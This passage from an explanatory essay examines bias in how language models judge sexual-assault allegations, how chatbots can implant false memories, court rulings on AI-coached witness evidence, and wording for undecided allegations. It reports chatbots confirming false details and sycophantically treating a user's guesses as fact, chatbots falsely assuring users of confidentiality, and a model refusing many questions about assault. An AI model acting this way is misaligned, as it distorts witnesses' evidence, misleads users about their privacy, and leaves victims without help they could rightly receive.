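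Whether the lean towards belief harms an accused person therefore depends on what the estimate is used to decide. An estimate of 64% is too low for a criminal conviction but high enough for the accused to lose a civil case. If Colin's manager asks a chatbot how likely Ruth's complaint is to be true and reads "64%", he may not consider which standard of proof applies.

The swaps in the transcript gave mixed results. The odds of a guilty verdict were 1.58 times as high for a White defendant as for a Black one, and the human jurors had also been harsher on White defendants. Nothing in the evidence justifies this difference, which arose partly because the models rated the White man as more typical of sex offenders. The odds were 1.25 times as high for the dentist as for the landscaper. A reporting delay of 5 years instead of 35 multiplied the odds of a guilty verdict by 1.60, and the models also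 rated the accuser's memory as stronger after the shorter delay. Memory does fade over decades, so this result does not reflect the myth that real victims report at once. A test of that myth would compare a delay of an hour with a delay of a month.

Having five accusers instead of one multiplied the odds by 18. Sun and colleagues treat this as a bias and call the underlying inference a logical fallacy, which goes too far. If five people who have never spoken to each other accuse the same man, he can be innocent only if all five separately lied or made a mistake. Such evidence has some weight, but courts often restrict it because jurors may give it too much. Whether 18 is too high depends on how independent the accusers are, and there is no correct figure to compare it with.

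The study also shows why researchers should keep the versions in separate conversations. Sun and colleagues gave the models some pairs of transcripts side by side and asked which defendant was more likely to be guilty. o1 consistently chose the landscaper, while Claude mostly refused to choose. But when the models saw one transcript at a time, the dentist fared worse. A developer who asks a model whether a defendant's job matters may therefore get an answer that is the opposite of how the model behaves in practice.

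### Sympathy for victims and myths about them

A model may also judge a person's character differently because something bad happened to her. Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, tested five models with a story about a student, Lucia, who lends a classmate her iPad. In one version the classmate returns it, and in the other the classmate breaks it. Lucia behaves identically in both, yet every model rated her moral character higher when the iPad was broken. The increase ranged from 0.5 to 1.9 points on a nine-point scale, and in a comparable experiment with people it was 0.5 points.

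The harm in this story is a given, but whether Ruth was harmed is in dispute. The same habit could lead a model to reason in a circle, assuming that she is a victim, inferring that she must be a good person and that her account is therefore reliable, and then concluding that she is a victim. Liu did not test the step from character to credibility.

A second story is much closer to Ruth's. Alicia meets Michael at a party and agrees to sexual intimacy, then wants to stop, and he forces her to continue. People rate such a victim's character about 0.9 points lower than that of a victim who never consented to anything. Liu reports no such penalty in the models, but the evidence is weak. Only the two ChatGPT models produced usable scores for both victims, and they gave both women the maximum of 9, so the scores can't show whether the models judged one more favorably.

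Liu also varied prestige. In an employment discrimination case, the models awarded between 1.6 and 3 times as much compensation when the employer was a prestigious company, compared with 3 times in the human data. DeepSeek gave a doctor who stole from patients a sentence about a year longer than a receptionist's, but the other models showed only small differences, in both directions. Like the result for the dentist, these results give no sign that models protect important people from blame. However, the tests were small, with ten runs of each prompt, and neither study included a case about a celebrity accused of assault.

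Rape myths favour the accused. *Reproduced by the Machine*, by Peleg-Koriat and colleagues, looked for them in language models' replies about intimate images shared without consent. According to *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch, 2026), the study varied the survivor's involvement, the length of the relationship and how much the image exposed. None of these changes who is responsible for sharing the image, so a model that blames the survivor more because she was more involved reproduces a rape myth.

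According to Omnicuris, the study tested four models on ten short scenarios, and all four mainly blamed the perpetrator. Some replies still contained implicit bias against the survivor. Grok 3's replies came closest to the myths, especially in the more complicated scenarios, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least inclined to blame the survivor. Omnicuris ranks the models but gives no rates, so the gap between best and worst could be large or small.

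Claude Sonnet 4 often gave no answer when the image was highly exposing. A researcher who leaves these refusals out of the count would make the model look fairer than it is, because it gives the least help to the people with the most to fear from an image. The model also refused many of Liu's questions about assault.

### How one model can make both mistakes

Sorted by the error they suggest, the studies look like this:

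| Study | Main result | Error it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | More blame when the conduct affects a woman | Overcorrection against people who wrong women, or undercorrection for the men they wrong |
| Si and colleagues | More blame for men who admit the same conduct | Unequal blame, but neither error in the strict sense, since nobody disputes the facts |
| Prama and colleagues | Less recognition of abuse when a man describes a woman | Undercorrection for these men |
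| Sun and colleagues | Higher estimates of guilt than people gave, but fewer convictions | A lean towards belief, without overcorrection in the verdicts |
| Liu | Higher moral ratings for people who have suffered harm | A possible first step towards overcorrection |
| Peleg-Koriat and colleagues | Traces of rape myths in some replies | Undercorrection |

The results in the table are consistent with each other because a single stereotype can produce errors in both directions. If a model has learned to associate men with doing harm and women with suffering it, it will be too quick to treat Ruth's accusation against Colin as proved. It will also be too slow to recognize abuse when a man describes what his girlfriend does to him, giving her the benefit of the doubt that it doesn't give Colin.

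A model can make both errors in one reply. It might tell a woman who says her ex-boyfriend posted her photos, "What he did is a crime and he should go to prison. In future, be more careful about whom you send pictures to." This declares him guilty on her word and then puts part of the responsibility on her. A test that records only whom the model holds mainly responsible would miss the blame in the second sentence.

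The two stages of training described earlier make such mixtures likely. The second stage can reward supportive answers, which changes how the model usually replies but doesn't necessarily remove the myths it learned in the first. An unusual detail, such as a victim having taken the photo herself, may lead the model to repeat those myths.

Developers can miss a model's bias if they look only at its average across all cases. Suppose a model wrongly treats 10 out of 100 women's accusations as proved and wrongly dismisses 10 out of 100 men's. On average, it appears to favour neither accusers nor accused people, even though it has treated 20 people unfairly. Telling the model to believe accusers more would help the men whose accusations it dismisses, but would harm more people accused by women. Telling it to be more sceptical would do the reverse. Developers need to measure both errors separately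 for men and women before trying to fix either.

### A test on real allegations

None of these studies ran a swap test on real allegations, with the denial and the evidence included. Researchers could build one from published judgments and disciplinary decisions. It should include convictions, acquittals, proven false reports like the Dutch one with the security footage, and unresolved cases. Researchers would have to change names, places and dates to protect the people involved and to stop a model from recalling the outcome. The most recent decisions are safest because they are less likely to be in the training data.

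Each case would then need several versions:

- The researchers swap the complainant's gender and the accused's gender independently, and do the same with race and with an invented celebrity status. People, not a model, check every rewrite. Both parties should appear by name equally often, so that one person's gender is no more prominent than the other's.
- In another version the user changes. Ruth asks in one conversation and Colin in the other, and each pastes in the same file containing both accounts.
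- One version changes something irrelevant, such as the day of the week. It shows how often verdicts move by chance.
- One version changes the kind of wrong, for instance from sexual assault to robbery. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) uses a similar control in a set of invented dilemmas, pairing abuse, which people associate with violence against women, with torture, which they don't. If a model protects women equally in both, it has a general habit. If it does so only for assault, the cause is more specific to that subject.
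- The final version adds real evidence, such as a message in which the accused apologizes for not stopping, or a recording that contradicts the complainant. Here the answer should change. A model that never moves would pass every other swap while ignoring the facts.

The models should answer in free text, in both the public app and the developer interface, and be allowed to reply "I can't tell." Raters would then read each answer with names and pronouns masked to hide the genders. They would separately record whether it treats the accusation as proved, whether it puts blame or unfounded doubt on the complainant, what help it offers and whether it refuses, because a single "who is at fault?" label would merge all of these.

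The number of cases needed depends on how small a bias the researchers want to detect. If a share *f* of pairs changes in either direction and the net effect is *d*, they need about 7.8 × *f* / *d*² independent cases to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect at the usual 5% significance level. With GPT-5 mini's 12% of changed pairs, detecting a net effect of eight percentage points requires roughly 150 cases, and detecting four points requires nearly 600. Running the same case a hundred times doesn't replace new cases, because the result might be peculiar to that case.

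For each swap, the researchers would report the changes in each direction next to the changes from the irrelevant edit. They would also report how often each error occurs overall, because a model that blamed every complainant for drinking would show no gender bias.

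## Can a chatbot change what a person remembers or says in evidence?

The swap tests measure how a model responds to a fixed account, but in a real conversation the account can change. Ruth may discuss that night with a chatbot many times before anyone interviews her. If the chatbot suggests a detail she hadn't mentioned, she may later remember it as something she saw or felt.

### How a suggestion gets into a memory

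People remember an event by rebuilding it from fragments, general knowledge and things they have heard since, and they can't always tell which part came from where. This can create a false memory, a recollection of something that did not happen or that happened differently.

The wording of a question can change what a person remembers. *Visual memory* describes a classic experiment in which the psychologists Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed people films of car crashes and then asked how fast the cars had been going. People estimated 32 miles per hour on average when the question said the cars "contacted" each other, and 41 when it said they "smashed". The wording also affected what people reported a week later, including whether they had seen broken glass.

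A leading question gives the witness information that should have come from the witness. Confirming feedback makes this worse. If a witness guesses and the questioner replies "That's right", the guess seems to have independent support, and the witness may forget it was a guess.

### The robbery experiment

Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, ran the first experiment on whether a chatbot can give a witness false memories. They showed 200 people a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security video of an armed robbery and divided them into four groups of 50. The control group got no questions at this stage. A second group filled in a survey of 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which contained something false. One asked about a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", although the robbers had come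 on foot. A third group got the same questions from a scripted chatbot that moved on after each answer, and the fourth got them from a generative chatbot that commented on each answer. Both chatbots claimed to work for the police.

Everyone answered 25 questions about the video after a short break and again a week later. Chan and colleagues counted a false memory whenever someone leaned towards "yes" on one of the five false details. The table shows how often that happened.

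| Group | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Generative chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

These figures are shares of the five details, although the paper sometimes describes them as shares of people. People who talked to the generative chatbot accepted an average of 1.82 false details, compared with 1.34 for the scripted chatbot and 0.54 for the control group. The two chatbots asked identical questions, so the comments account for the difference of about one false detail for every two witnesses.

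The generative chatbot confirmed false details because Chan and colleagues had told it to. They instructed GPT-4, the OpenAI model behind it, to call an answer consistent with the evidence if it was correct or accepted a false detail. If a participant resisted a false detail, the chatbot disagreed. One participant correctly doubted that any of the robbers had a tattoo. The chatbot replied that this didn't match the records and that few people had noticed the tattoo. The participant later reported having seen one.

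The experiment therefore shows what a chatbot can do to a witness, but not how often ordinary chatbots do it. Ruth's chatbot has no list of false details to plant, but sycophancy may still lead it to give the confirming feedback without being instructed to. If Ruth guesses that Colin had locked the door, a sycophantic chatbot may treat the guess as a fact and explain why the locked door matters.

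A week later, people who had used the generative chatbot still had their false memories, but the control group had nearly twice as many as before, so the gap between the groups shrank from about 26 percentage points to 16. Chan and colleagues suggest that people had begun to confuse what they saw with what they had since imagined or heard. The first round of test questions may have contributed, since it asked everyone about details such as the tattoo.

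Chan and colleagues also report that the generative chatbot roughly doubled people's confidence in their false memories, from 0.475 to 1.02 on a scale that ends at 3. But any false memory scored at least 1, so the 0.475 average must include zeros for people who had none. A group with more false memories would therefore have a higher average even if nobody felt more certain.

### Later experiments

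A follow-up by largely the same team used subtler misinformation. In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) gave 180 people a news article to read. Some then read an honest or misleading AI summary of it, others discussed it with an honest or misleading chatbot, and a fifth group did neither. People who had talked to the misleading chatbot recalled the most false points and the fewest true ones. Those who read the misleading summary also had more false memories, but the difference was too small to rule out chance, according to Hedrih (2026) in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*.

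In this study, the people who had talked to the misleading chatbot were the least confident in their memories, which doesn't fit the robbery result. They were also remembering an article about Thai elections, drug development or shoplifting, and were tested straight afterwards. An event someone lived through may be harder to alter.

Pictures can have a similar effect. The MIT Media Lab, where much of this research takes place, reports that people shown AI-generated videos made from AI-edited images had 2.05 times as many false recollections as a control group. Someone who asks an image generator to recreate the room where they were assaulted would run a similar risk. No independent group appears to have repeated the robbery experiment.

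A chatbot can also help a witness remember. Dando and Adam (2025), in *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, tested a scripted chatbot that asked brief questions based on British police guidance and stored the answers. Ninety people witnessed a mock event. Ten minutes later, a third gave a short account to the chatbot, a third gave one to a person, and a third gave none. When a human interviewer questioned everyone in depth a week later, the chatbot group recalled an average of 56.7 correct details, compared with 52.5 for people who had first talked to a person and 38.2 for those who had given no early account. Accuracy was also slightly higher in the two groups that had given an early account, at 89% to 90% compared with 85%. It is unclear how many details people invented, because the paper's text and table are inconsistent on this.

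Unlike the harmful chatbots, ChatCharlie collected an account without giving an opinion on it. Ordinary chatbots usually do give one, since almost all their replies comment on what the user has just typed.

### From a robbery to memories of abuse

In these experiments, the planted memories were of childhood events milder than abuse, because no ethics committee would allow a researcher to try to convince people that a relative had raped them.

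The best-known example is the "lost in the mall" study, which Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell published in 1995. *Current state of 'lost in the mall'* (Drouin, Ross and Cornelius, 2025) reviews the study and the dispute that followed. Loftus and Pickrell gave 24 students four stories about their childhood. Relatives had supplied three of them, and the researchers had made up the fourth, in which the student got lost in a shopping centre at about the age of five. After two interviews, about 25% of the students seemed to remember getting lost. In a 2023 replication with 123 people, 35% did, but only 8% had what the researchers called a full memory, while the other 27% had a partial one.

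Those figures depend on who decides what counts as a memory. When participants in the replication judged for themselves, only 14% said they remembered getting lost. Another 52% believed it had happened but had no memory of it. Two critics, Bernice Andrews and Chris Brewin, re-examined the transcripts and found that people with a supposed false memory mentioned, on average, only 1.47 of the story's six main details. About half of them described something similar that may really have happened, such as getting lost somewhere else. Andrews and Brewin think the true rate may be as low as 4%.

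Defenders of the research reply that real memories also lose details and absorb parts of other events, so a patchy memory can still be false. They also object to the list of six details, which included the child's age, because people rarely mention their age when they tell such a story. Neither side denies that suggestion can produce some false memories of childhood, but they disagree about how many of the reported cases count as false memories.

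The distinction between belief and memory also applies to the robbery experiment. The participant who reported the tattoo may have pictured one, or may just have trusted a police chatbot that claimed to have records. A witness could mislead a court either way, but someone who only believes a detail may admit, if asked, that they don't remember seeing it.

The rate at which people form false memories of getting lost can't be applied to abuse. Getting lost is common and easy to imagine, and most people would probably resist the idea that their father had raped them. But a few conversations about a shopping centre are also much weaker pressure than months of conversations with someone who wants to know why they are unhappy. In one study that tried to plant memories of more serious events, 26% of students developed a complete false memory of an event such as a serious animal attack.

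Drouin and colleagues describe a model by Ira Hyman and Erica Kleinknecht in which a person develops a false memory only after finding the event plausible, forming a picture or story of it, and then mistaking that picture or story for an experience. A chatbot could help with the first two steps in a single evening. For example, a user might ask why he feels anxious around his uncle, and the chatbot might tell him that such feelings can be a sign of forgotten abuse. If he asks what might have happened, it might describe a scene. Weeks later, without using the chatbot again, he could mistake that scene for something he experienced.

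### Can people forget abuse and remember it later?

Some therapists believe that the mind can repress a traumatic memory, keeping it intact but out of reach until treatment brings it back. In the 1980s and 1990s, some of them searched for such memories in patients who recalled no abuse. *In a UK sample, EMDR and other trauma therapists indicate beliefs* lists the techniques they used, which included dream analysis, guided imagery, hypnosis and instructions to remember. A chatbot can use most of these methods on request.

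Sceptics argue that people generally remember traumatic events well, and that nobody can test a theory about memories that are by definition out of reach. *The recovery and retraction of memories of abuse* (Otgaar, Mangiulli and colleagues, 2025) reviews 17 articles on "retractors", people who say they were abused and later withdraw the claim. Many had recovered the memories with a therapist who was convinced that the abuse had happened. One retractor, Lynn Price Gondolf, told her therapist that her uncle had repeatedly raped her as a child. The therapist thought this could not fully explain such severe symptoms, and kept suggesting that her parents had abused her too. Gondolf came to believe it, and took years to conclude that they had not.

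The people around a child can have the same effect. In 1991 a US court sentenced Melvin Quinney to 20 years in prison, largely on the evidence of his ten-year-old son, John. John had at first denied any abuse, but relatives, friends and psychologists kept suggesting it to him. He retracted the accusation in 2014 and succeeded in clearing his father in 2023.

Retractions are not proof either. Otgaar and colleagues cite some scholars who object that a person can withdraw a true account, as Marie did in Lynnwood, and that earlier findings about retractors can't be applied to all of them. Suggestion can also come from someone who doubts the abuse. *A Case Study on Drug-Assisted Psychotherapy and Recovering and Retracting Beliefs* (2025) describes a man whom a psychiatrist questioned suggestively under sedation, and who then came to believe that his father had abused him. He dropped the belief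 after reading a newspaper article about psychiatrists who implant false memories. The article may have helped him see what had happened, but it was also a suggestion.

There is good evidence that people can recover memories of real abuse. Dodier, Barzykowski and Souchay (2023), in *Recovered memories of trauma as a special (or not so special) form*, describe a 16-year-old who heard her great-uncle's name in conversation and suddenly remembered that he had sexually abused her when she was eight. In their account, which does not rely on repression, a young child may find abuse strange without understanding it, and then not think about it for years. A name or a place later brings the memory back, and the adult recognizes it as abuse. Other people have talked about the abuse before but forgotten that they did, so the memory feels new.

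A survey of 3,346 people in France, cited by Otgaar and colleagues, found that about a third of those who reported a recovered memory said they had always had the memory and had only reinterpreted it. Of the memories that people had been unaware of, 90% came back outside therapy. This is evidence against the idea that therapists create most recovered memories, but it doesn't show that the memories are accurate, because many followed conversations with friends or media coverage of abuse, which can also be suggestive.

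The main US manual of psychiatric diagnoses recognizes "dissociative amnesia", an inability to recall personal events that are usually traumatic, and believers in repression can point to this diagnosis. *False memories in forensic psychology* cites a review of all 128 cases published in English-language journals between 2000 and 2020, which concluded that they did not meet the manual's criteria. These include ruling out ordinary forgetting, drugs and brain injury.

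Dodier and colleagues propose assessing a particular memory by how it came back, which doesn't require resolving the dispute about repression. They consider a memory most reliable if it returned spontaneously after a chance reminder, and least reliable if it emerged while someone was searching for it under suggestive guidance. A memory that emerges in a conversation with a chatbot could fall anywhere on that scale. A user might mention a holiday and suddenly remember what a neighbour did, or might spend weeks asking the model to help find the hidden cause of their depression.

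### What users say about chatbots and abuse

The Irish Examiner's *ChatGPT driving rise in reports of 'satanic' organised ritual abuse, say experts* reports that the UK's National Association of People Abused in Childhood has seen a sustained rise in reports of organized ritual abuse, meaning abuse with ritual elements by families or groups. Of 36,700 calls to the charity over nine years, 1,310 mentioned it. A growing number of callers say AI led them to report the abuse, and some say ChatGPT referred them. The charity's chief executive, Gabrielle Shaw, said there were mixed feelings about people using ChatGPT as therapy, but that a route into support had to be a good thing.

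The report does not say that any caller recovered a memory through a chatbot. *AI Therapy, the Return of Ritual Abuse Narratives*, an article on the Pagan news site The Wild Hunt, is more sceptical, suggesting that chatbots that affirm whatever users say may reinforce misunderstandings. It compares the reports with the "satanic panic" of the 1980s and 1990s, when suggestive questioning produced many claims of ritual abuse that investigators could not confirm. But British courts have acknowledged ritual elements in 14 criminal cases of sexual abuse since 1982, so a listener can't dismiss every such report as fantasy.

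The chat logs could help decide between these readings, but nobody appears to have published any. If a caller described the abuse first and the chatbot gave them a phone number, it did what a good friend would do. If the caller described nightmares and the chatbot brought up ritual abuse, it may have planted the idea.

The closest thing to a documented case is a second-hand account. A woman told a journalist that her estranged husband, who had developed a range of strange beliefs, credited AI with bringing back a repressed memory of a babysitter trying to drown him when he was a toddler. Adults rarely remember anything from so early in life, which is a reason to doubt the memory regardless of what the AI said.

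### Suggestive and open questions

Ruth wrote to the chatbot two days after the party, so hers is not a recovered memory, but she had been drinking and may not remember everything. Suppose she writes that she froze and isn't sure why she couldn't get up. A chatbot that asks leading questions might reply, "Was he holding your wrists?" She answers that he might have been. The chatbot then says, "That makes sense. When someone pins you down, your body can shut down to protect you." Ruth only said "might", but the chatbot treats it as fact and uses it to explain why she froze. By the time she talks to an investigator, she may remember Colin holding her wrists.

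If the detail is false, it harms both Colin and Ruth. He faces an allegation of force that she did not originally make. If he can show that the detail came from a chatbot, people may doubt the rest of her account, including the parts she remembered without help.

A chatbot could ask Ruth an open question, such as "What do you remember about that part?" If she said it was a blur, it could reply, "That's all right. You don't have to fill it in." Neither message introduces a detail about the night. Often the chatbot needn't ask at all, since Ruth can find a doctor or a support service without explaining why she froze.

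Repeating an open question can also make it suggestive. If the chatbot asks three times what else happened, Ruth may conclude that something is missing and start to guess. In the 2023 shopping-centre replication, more people reported the false memory in later interviews than in the first booklet.

A chatbot can still reply warmly without adding to Ruth's account of what happened. "That sounds frightening" responds only to what she felt. "He obviously planned it" sounds just as sympathetic but adds a claim about Colin. The same care protects Ruth when Colin is the user. If he writes that he thinks she pulled him towards her, and the chatbot calls this a clear sign of consent, he may become sure of a movement he had only half remembered.

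### The complainant who prepared with AI

In *R v FGD* (2026), a case in the English Court of Appeal, the complainant in a rape trial, whom the judges call C, had used AI to prepare for cross-examination. C and the defendant knew each other and had previously had consensual sex. On the night of the alleged rape, C had drunk alcohol and taken drugs. The prosecution argued that C would not have consented and was in no state to do so. The defence said that there had been no penetration or, if there had been, that C had consented. C was the only prosecution witness.

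The AI documents came to light by accident. When the defence lawyer challenged C about their whereabouts at a particular time, C searched their cloud storage at home and brought screenshots to court the next day. The defence asked to see everything on C's phone, and the trial judge ordered a full download. It contained two documents with a summary of what C had recalled about the night, followed by 24 questions a defence lawyer might ask about consent, physical evidence and C's behaviour afterwards, each with a suggested answer. C said they had put material into an AI to prepare for court. The defence did not accept that an AI had written the documents, but the appeal proceeded on the basis that one had.

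The chatbot introduced the questions considerately, warning C that the section would be hard and advising C to have someone nearby. It then offered a summary "so that you can see how strong and consistent your account actually is". This was confirming feedback on C's whole account, and the chatbot had no way to check any of it.

English law allows witnesses to be familiarized with the trial process, such as the layout of the courtroom, the order of events and what each person there does, but bans coaching them on their evidence. The leading case is *R v Momodou and Limani* (2005), in which guards at an immigration centre had attended training before giving evidence about a disturbance there. The Court of Appeal said that even one-to-one training by an outsider can make an honest witness change the emphasis of an account to fit what seems expected, and that a dishonest witness quickly learns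 how to improve a story. The ban applies to both prosecution and defence witnesses.

For Ruth, the line might run like this:

| What she asks | Familiarization | Coaching |
|---|---|---|
| "What will cross-examination be like?" | Colin's lawyer will put his account to her and may suggest that she is lying. | A list of likely questions about that night, with answers. |
| "What if I can't remember?" | She can say that she doesn't remember. | A plausible way to fill the gap. |
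| "What if I don't understand a question?" | She can ask the lawyer to repeat or rephrase it. | An explanation of what the lawyer is trying to prove and how to avoid helping him. |
| "Does my account sound convincing?" | The jury will decide that, and her job is to say what she remembers. | A new version in a better order, without the weak points. |

The judges in *R v FGD* wrote that witness training is forbidden "in all jurisdictions". They presumably meant every branch of the English courts, because lawyers in the United States routinely rehearse witnesses. A chatbot trained on American advice might therefore offer an English complainant help that could damage the case.

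### Why the prosecution could continue

The trial judge decided that the documents were evidence of coaching and that a fair trial had become impossible. He stayed the proceedings, which stopped the prosecution. The defence had argued that no amount of cross-examination could separate C's own evidence from what someone else had supplied.

The Court of Appeal reversed the decision in June 2026 and ordered a retrial. It did not say the coaching was acceptable, and the prosecution did not defend it. The judges held that a stay is a last resort and the trial judge had not explained why ordinary measures would fail. The jury could read the documents, hear C answer questions about them and receive a strong warning from the judge. The judge in *Momodou* had given such a warning and let the trial continue, and the Court of Appeal had approved.

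This was easier because C had texted friends at the time and had given the police a recorded interview soon after first complaining to them, apparently years before using AI. In English rape trials the jury usually watches that interview as the complainant's main evidence. So the AI could have affected only C's answers in cross-examination, and the jury could compare those with the earlier account.

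The judges also pointed out that coaching normally happens in private and leaves no full record, so nobody can find out exactly what the coach suggested. Here, everything the AI had given C was in writing, but the judges did not know what C had typed to get it. If one of the suggested answers contained a detail missing from the police interview, the documents alone would not show whether C had remembered it later and told the AI, or the AI had made it up.

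The defence also had a valid concern, which written records can't fully resolve. A jury can see that C's words in court match a suggested answer, but it can't see whether C's memory has changed, and C may not know either. The early interview is the better safeguard because it shows what C said before the AI could have influenced it.

Ruth doesn't have that safeguard, because nobody has interviewed her when she writes to the chatbot. If it produces "one clear picture" of the night and she then speaks to the police or her employer, its version may shape her first formal account. The reasoning that saved the prosecution in *R v FGD* would then help her much less.

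The judges advised that all witnesses should be firmly discouraged from using AI to prepare their evidence. In an extreme case, a court might exclude that evidence. The judges also warned that AI use can expose a complainant to a wider search of their phone and online activity. They were uneasy about the full download of C's phone, though they accepted it had produced highly relevant documents. This warning bears on what chatbots tell users about confidentiality. *Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots* (2026), an editorial in a forensic psychiatry journal, cites press investigations in which chatbots from Character AI and Meta assured users that their conversations were confidential, although the companies' privacy policies allowed them to use and share the content.

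### The officer who wanted the judge to weep

AI can also change a victim's evidence without changing the victim's memory. *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* (Dolan and Hill, 2026) describes *R v Gibson*, decided in September 2026. Jerome Gibson had pleaded guilty to causing grievous bodily harm, threatening someone with a blade and damaging property. Before sentencing, a police officer uploaded the victim's interview to Microsoft Copilot and asked for the most impactful possible victim personal statement, which tells the court how a crime has affected the victim. The officer quoted the sentencing guideline, asked for a statement that would meet its higher category of harm, and said the aim was the highest sentence and a "tear-jerking" text.

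The statement drew on things the victim had said, but the Court of Appeal thought it read like advocacy. The court called the officer's conduct "deplorable" and said that no police officer should ever prepare a witness statement in this way. Gibson still lost on this point because the statement had not increased his 44-month sentence. The sentencing judge had relied only on facts from the interview, namely that Gibson wore a balaclava and that the victim feared he would kill her.

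Gibson's guilt was not in dispute, but Colin denies Ruth's allegation. An exaggerated statement would be more dangerous in her case because it could affect the verdict as well as the punishment. It could also hurt Ruth. If she wrote "I froze" and the chatbot changed it to "I was paralysed with terror as he overpowered me", Colin's lawyer could ask her when he overpowered her. She would have to disown part of her statement, and the jury might think she had changed her story.

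People may still help a witness with a statement. The barristers Dolan and Hill note that police officers often write statements from what witnesses tell them, and that lawyers may point out something relevant that a draft omits. The content must be the witness's own uninfluenced evidence, limited to facts, and the witness must read it or hear it read before signing. Correcting the spelling in Ruth's complaint to her employer probably does no harm, but making it more persuasive can change the evidence, even if every sentence is based on something she said.

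### What a chatbot can safely do for Ruth

Much of the help Ruth needs has no effect on her evidence. A chatbot can comfort her, help her find care and explain how complaints and trials work, all without asking for many details of the night.

The chatbot can also suggest that Ruth write down what she remembers. Dando and Adam's experiment supports giving an account early, and the recorded interview in *R v FGD* shows how useful such an account can be in court. The evidence for a private written record after a sexual assault is indirect, because Dando and Adam's participants had only witnessed a mock event and gave their first account within minutes. Ruth may also find writing painful, so the chatbot should offer it as a choice.

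She has already made a start without knowing it. Her first message, typed before the chatbot had replied, is an account in her own words, written two days after the event. She should keep it exactly as it is. A fair reply might include the following:

I'm sorry you're dealing with this. If you feel able to, it may help to write down what you remember in your own words before you talk it through with me or anyone else. You could put today's date on it, say where you're unsure, and leave gaps where you don't remember. I'd suggest saving it outside this chat, together with your first message, and not asking me to improve either of them. If you remember more later, you can add it with a new date and leave the original unchanged. These notes and this chat may not stay private if there is an investigation.

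The last sentence may put some people off writing anything, but Ruth needs to know it before she decides. An early record can also contain mistakes. If she writes that she left at eleven and a taxi receipt shows one o'clock, Colin's lawyer will probably ask about it, even though people often get times wrong after trauma or drinking.

The record protects Colin as well. If Ruth later says he held her wrists, an investigator can check whether she mentioned it before the chatbot did. If she did, the record supports her, and Colin can't easily blame the chatbot for the detail.

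If Ruth asks for a timeline anyway, the chatbot can give her headings such as "before the party", "at the flat" and "afterwards", and let her fill them in. If she pastes in her notes and asks whether they are consistent, it should explain why it won't assess them. If she has already rehearsed her answers with a chatbot, she should keep the whole conversation, including her own messages, because it is the best evidence of which words were hers. She should also tell the police or the prosecutor about it before she gives evidence.

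## Which words fit an allegation that has not been decided?

Ruth can leave her first message as it is, but anyone else who describes her allegation has to choose their words. A chatbot makes that choice when it replies to her, summarises her complaint for human resources or answers a question about a public case. Using words such as "claims" or "victim" can mean taking a side before anyone has weighed the evidence.

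### Words for what someone said

"Says" means only that a person made a statement. "Claims" means the same, but writers often use it for statements they doubt. RAINN's *Media guide reporting on sexual violence* (2025), from a US organisation that supports survivors, therefore replaces "she claimed she was raped" with "she reported she was raped". But "reported" may lead readers to think that a woman went to the police when she complained to her employer. "She reported the rape" also treats the rape as a fact, which "she reported that he raped her" avoids.

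"Alleged" means that someone has made an accusation and nobody has proved it. In *Reporting on rape* (2024), the UK campaign group End Violence Against Women objects that the press presents women's words as allegations while men simply deny them, which it argues puts the focus on proving her truth rather than his innocence. An accused man doesn't have to prove his innocence, but the complaint about unequal verbs is fair. An AI system can easily fix this by using "says" for both people, as in "Ruth says that she told Colin to stop, and Colin says that she consented."

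CDC's *Reporting on Sexual Violence*, a media guide from the US public health agency, warns that overusing "alleged" or "claimed" implies disbelief. The Associated Press (AP), a news agency whose stylebook many newsrooms follow, also discourages needless repetition. According to Writing Explained, AP tells reporters to use "alleged" for an unproved act and to say who made the allegation. "Alleged" should describe the part in dispute. Colin agrees that there was an encounter, so the word belongs with the sexual assault, as in RAINN's change from "alleged encounter" to "alleged sexual assault".

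"Admits" is a poor word for reporting what a complainant said. "Ruth admits she had been drinking" makes the drinking sound like an offence, and the CDC advises against the word because it implies responsibility and shame.

### Words for the people

AP objects to "victim" because the word implies that the other person is the perpetrator, according to The Chronicle of Higher Education's *Who legislates language change* (2018). Whether it does depends on what the two people disagree about. When Marie said a stranger had raped her, calling her a victim accused nobody in particular. Colin denies there was any assault, so calling Ruth the victim rejects his account.

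AP suggested "accuser" instead, if a reporter needs a shorthand. CDC objects that this word turns the victim into someone who does something to the perpetrator. CDC assumes here that the accusation is true, but "accuser" does define Ruth by what she did to Colin. CDC's table of terms, which comes from a survivors' coalition in Maine, gives "alleged victim" as the preferred term until there is a conviction. But it also warns against overusing "alleged", and another entry recommends "victim says".

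| Word | What it asserts | Does it fit Ruth or Colin now? |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | Someone wronged this person | Not in a neutral account, because Colin denies it |
| Survivor | The same, and that the person came through it | Only as Ruth's own word for herself |
| Alleged victim | Someone says this person suffered a wrong | Accurate, but can sound doubtful |
| Accuser | This person has accused someone | Accurate, but can sound hostile |
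| Complainant | This person has made a complaint | Yes, because Ruth complained to her employer |
| Perpetrator | This person did it | No |
| Accused | Someone has accused this person | Yes, though CDC prefers "alleged perpetrator" |
| Defendant | Someone has charged or sued this person | Not unless the case goes to court |

English judges use "complainant", and Sir Richard Henriques recommended it to the police in his review of Operation Midland. The word sounds legalistic and doesn't suit someone who has only told a friend. Names such as "Ruth" and "Colin" are better than any of these nouns when the reader knows who the people are and privacy allows.

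AP is also cautious about "survivor". It asks reporters to be specific instead, especially if the person was never in danger of death, according to wording reproduced by the Wisconsin Newspaper Association. Many people call themselves survivors, however, which is different from a reporter choosing the word for them.

### Does "victim" change what readers think?

Much of this advice rests on argument, but experiments have tested the word "victim". *Victim framing shapes attitudes across diverse contexts* (Flusberg, Donnelly and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 2,941 people in the United States. Each person read an invented news report. In one version, the headline and a quotation used "victim" for the person allegedly harmed. In another, they used it for the accused, usually in the phrase "victim of false allegations". A third version called nobody a victim.

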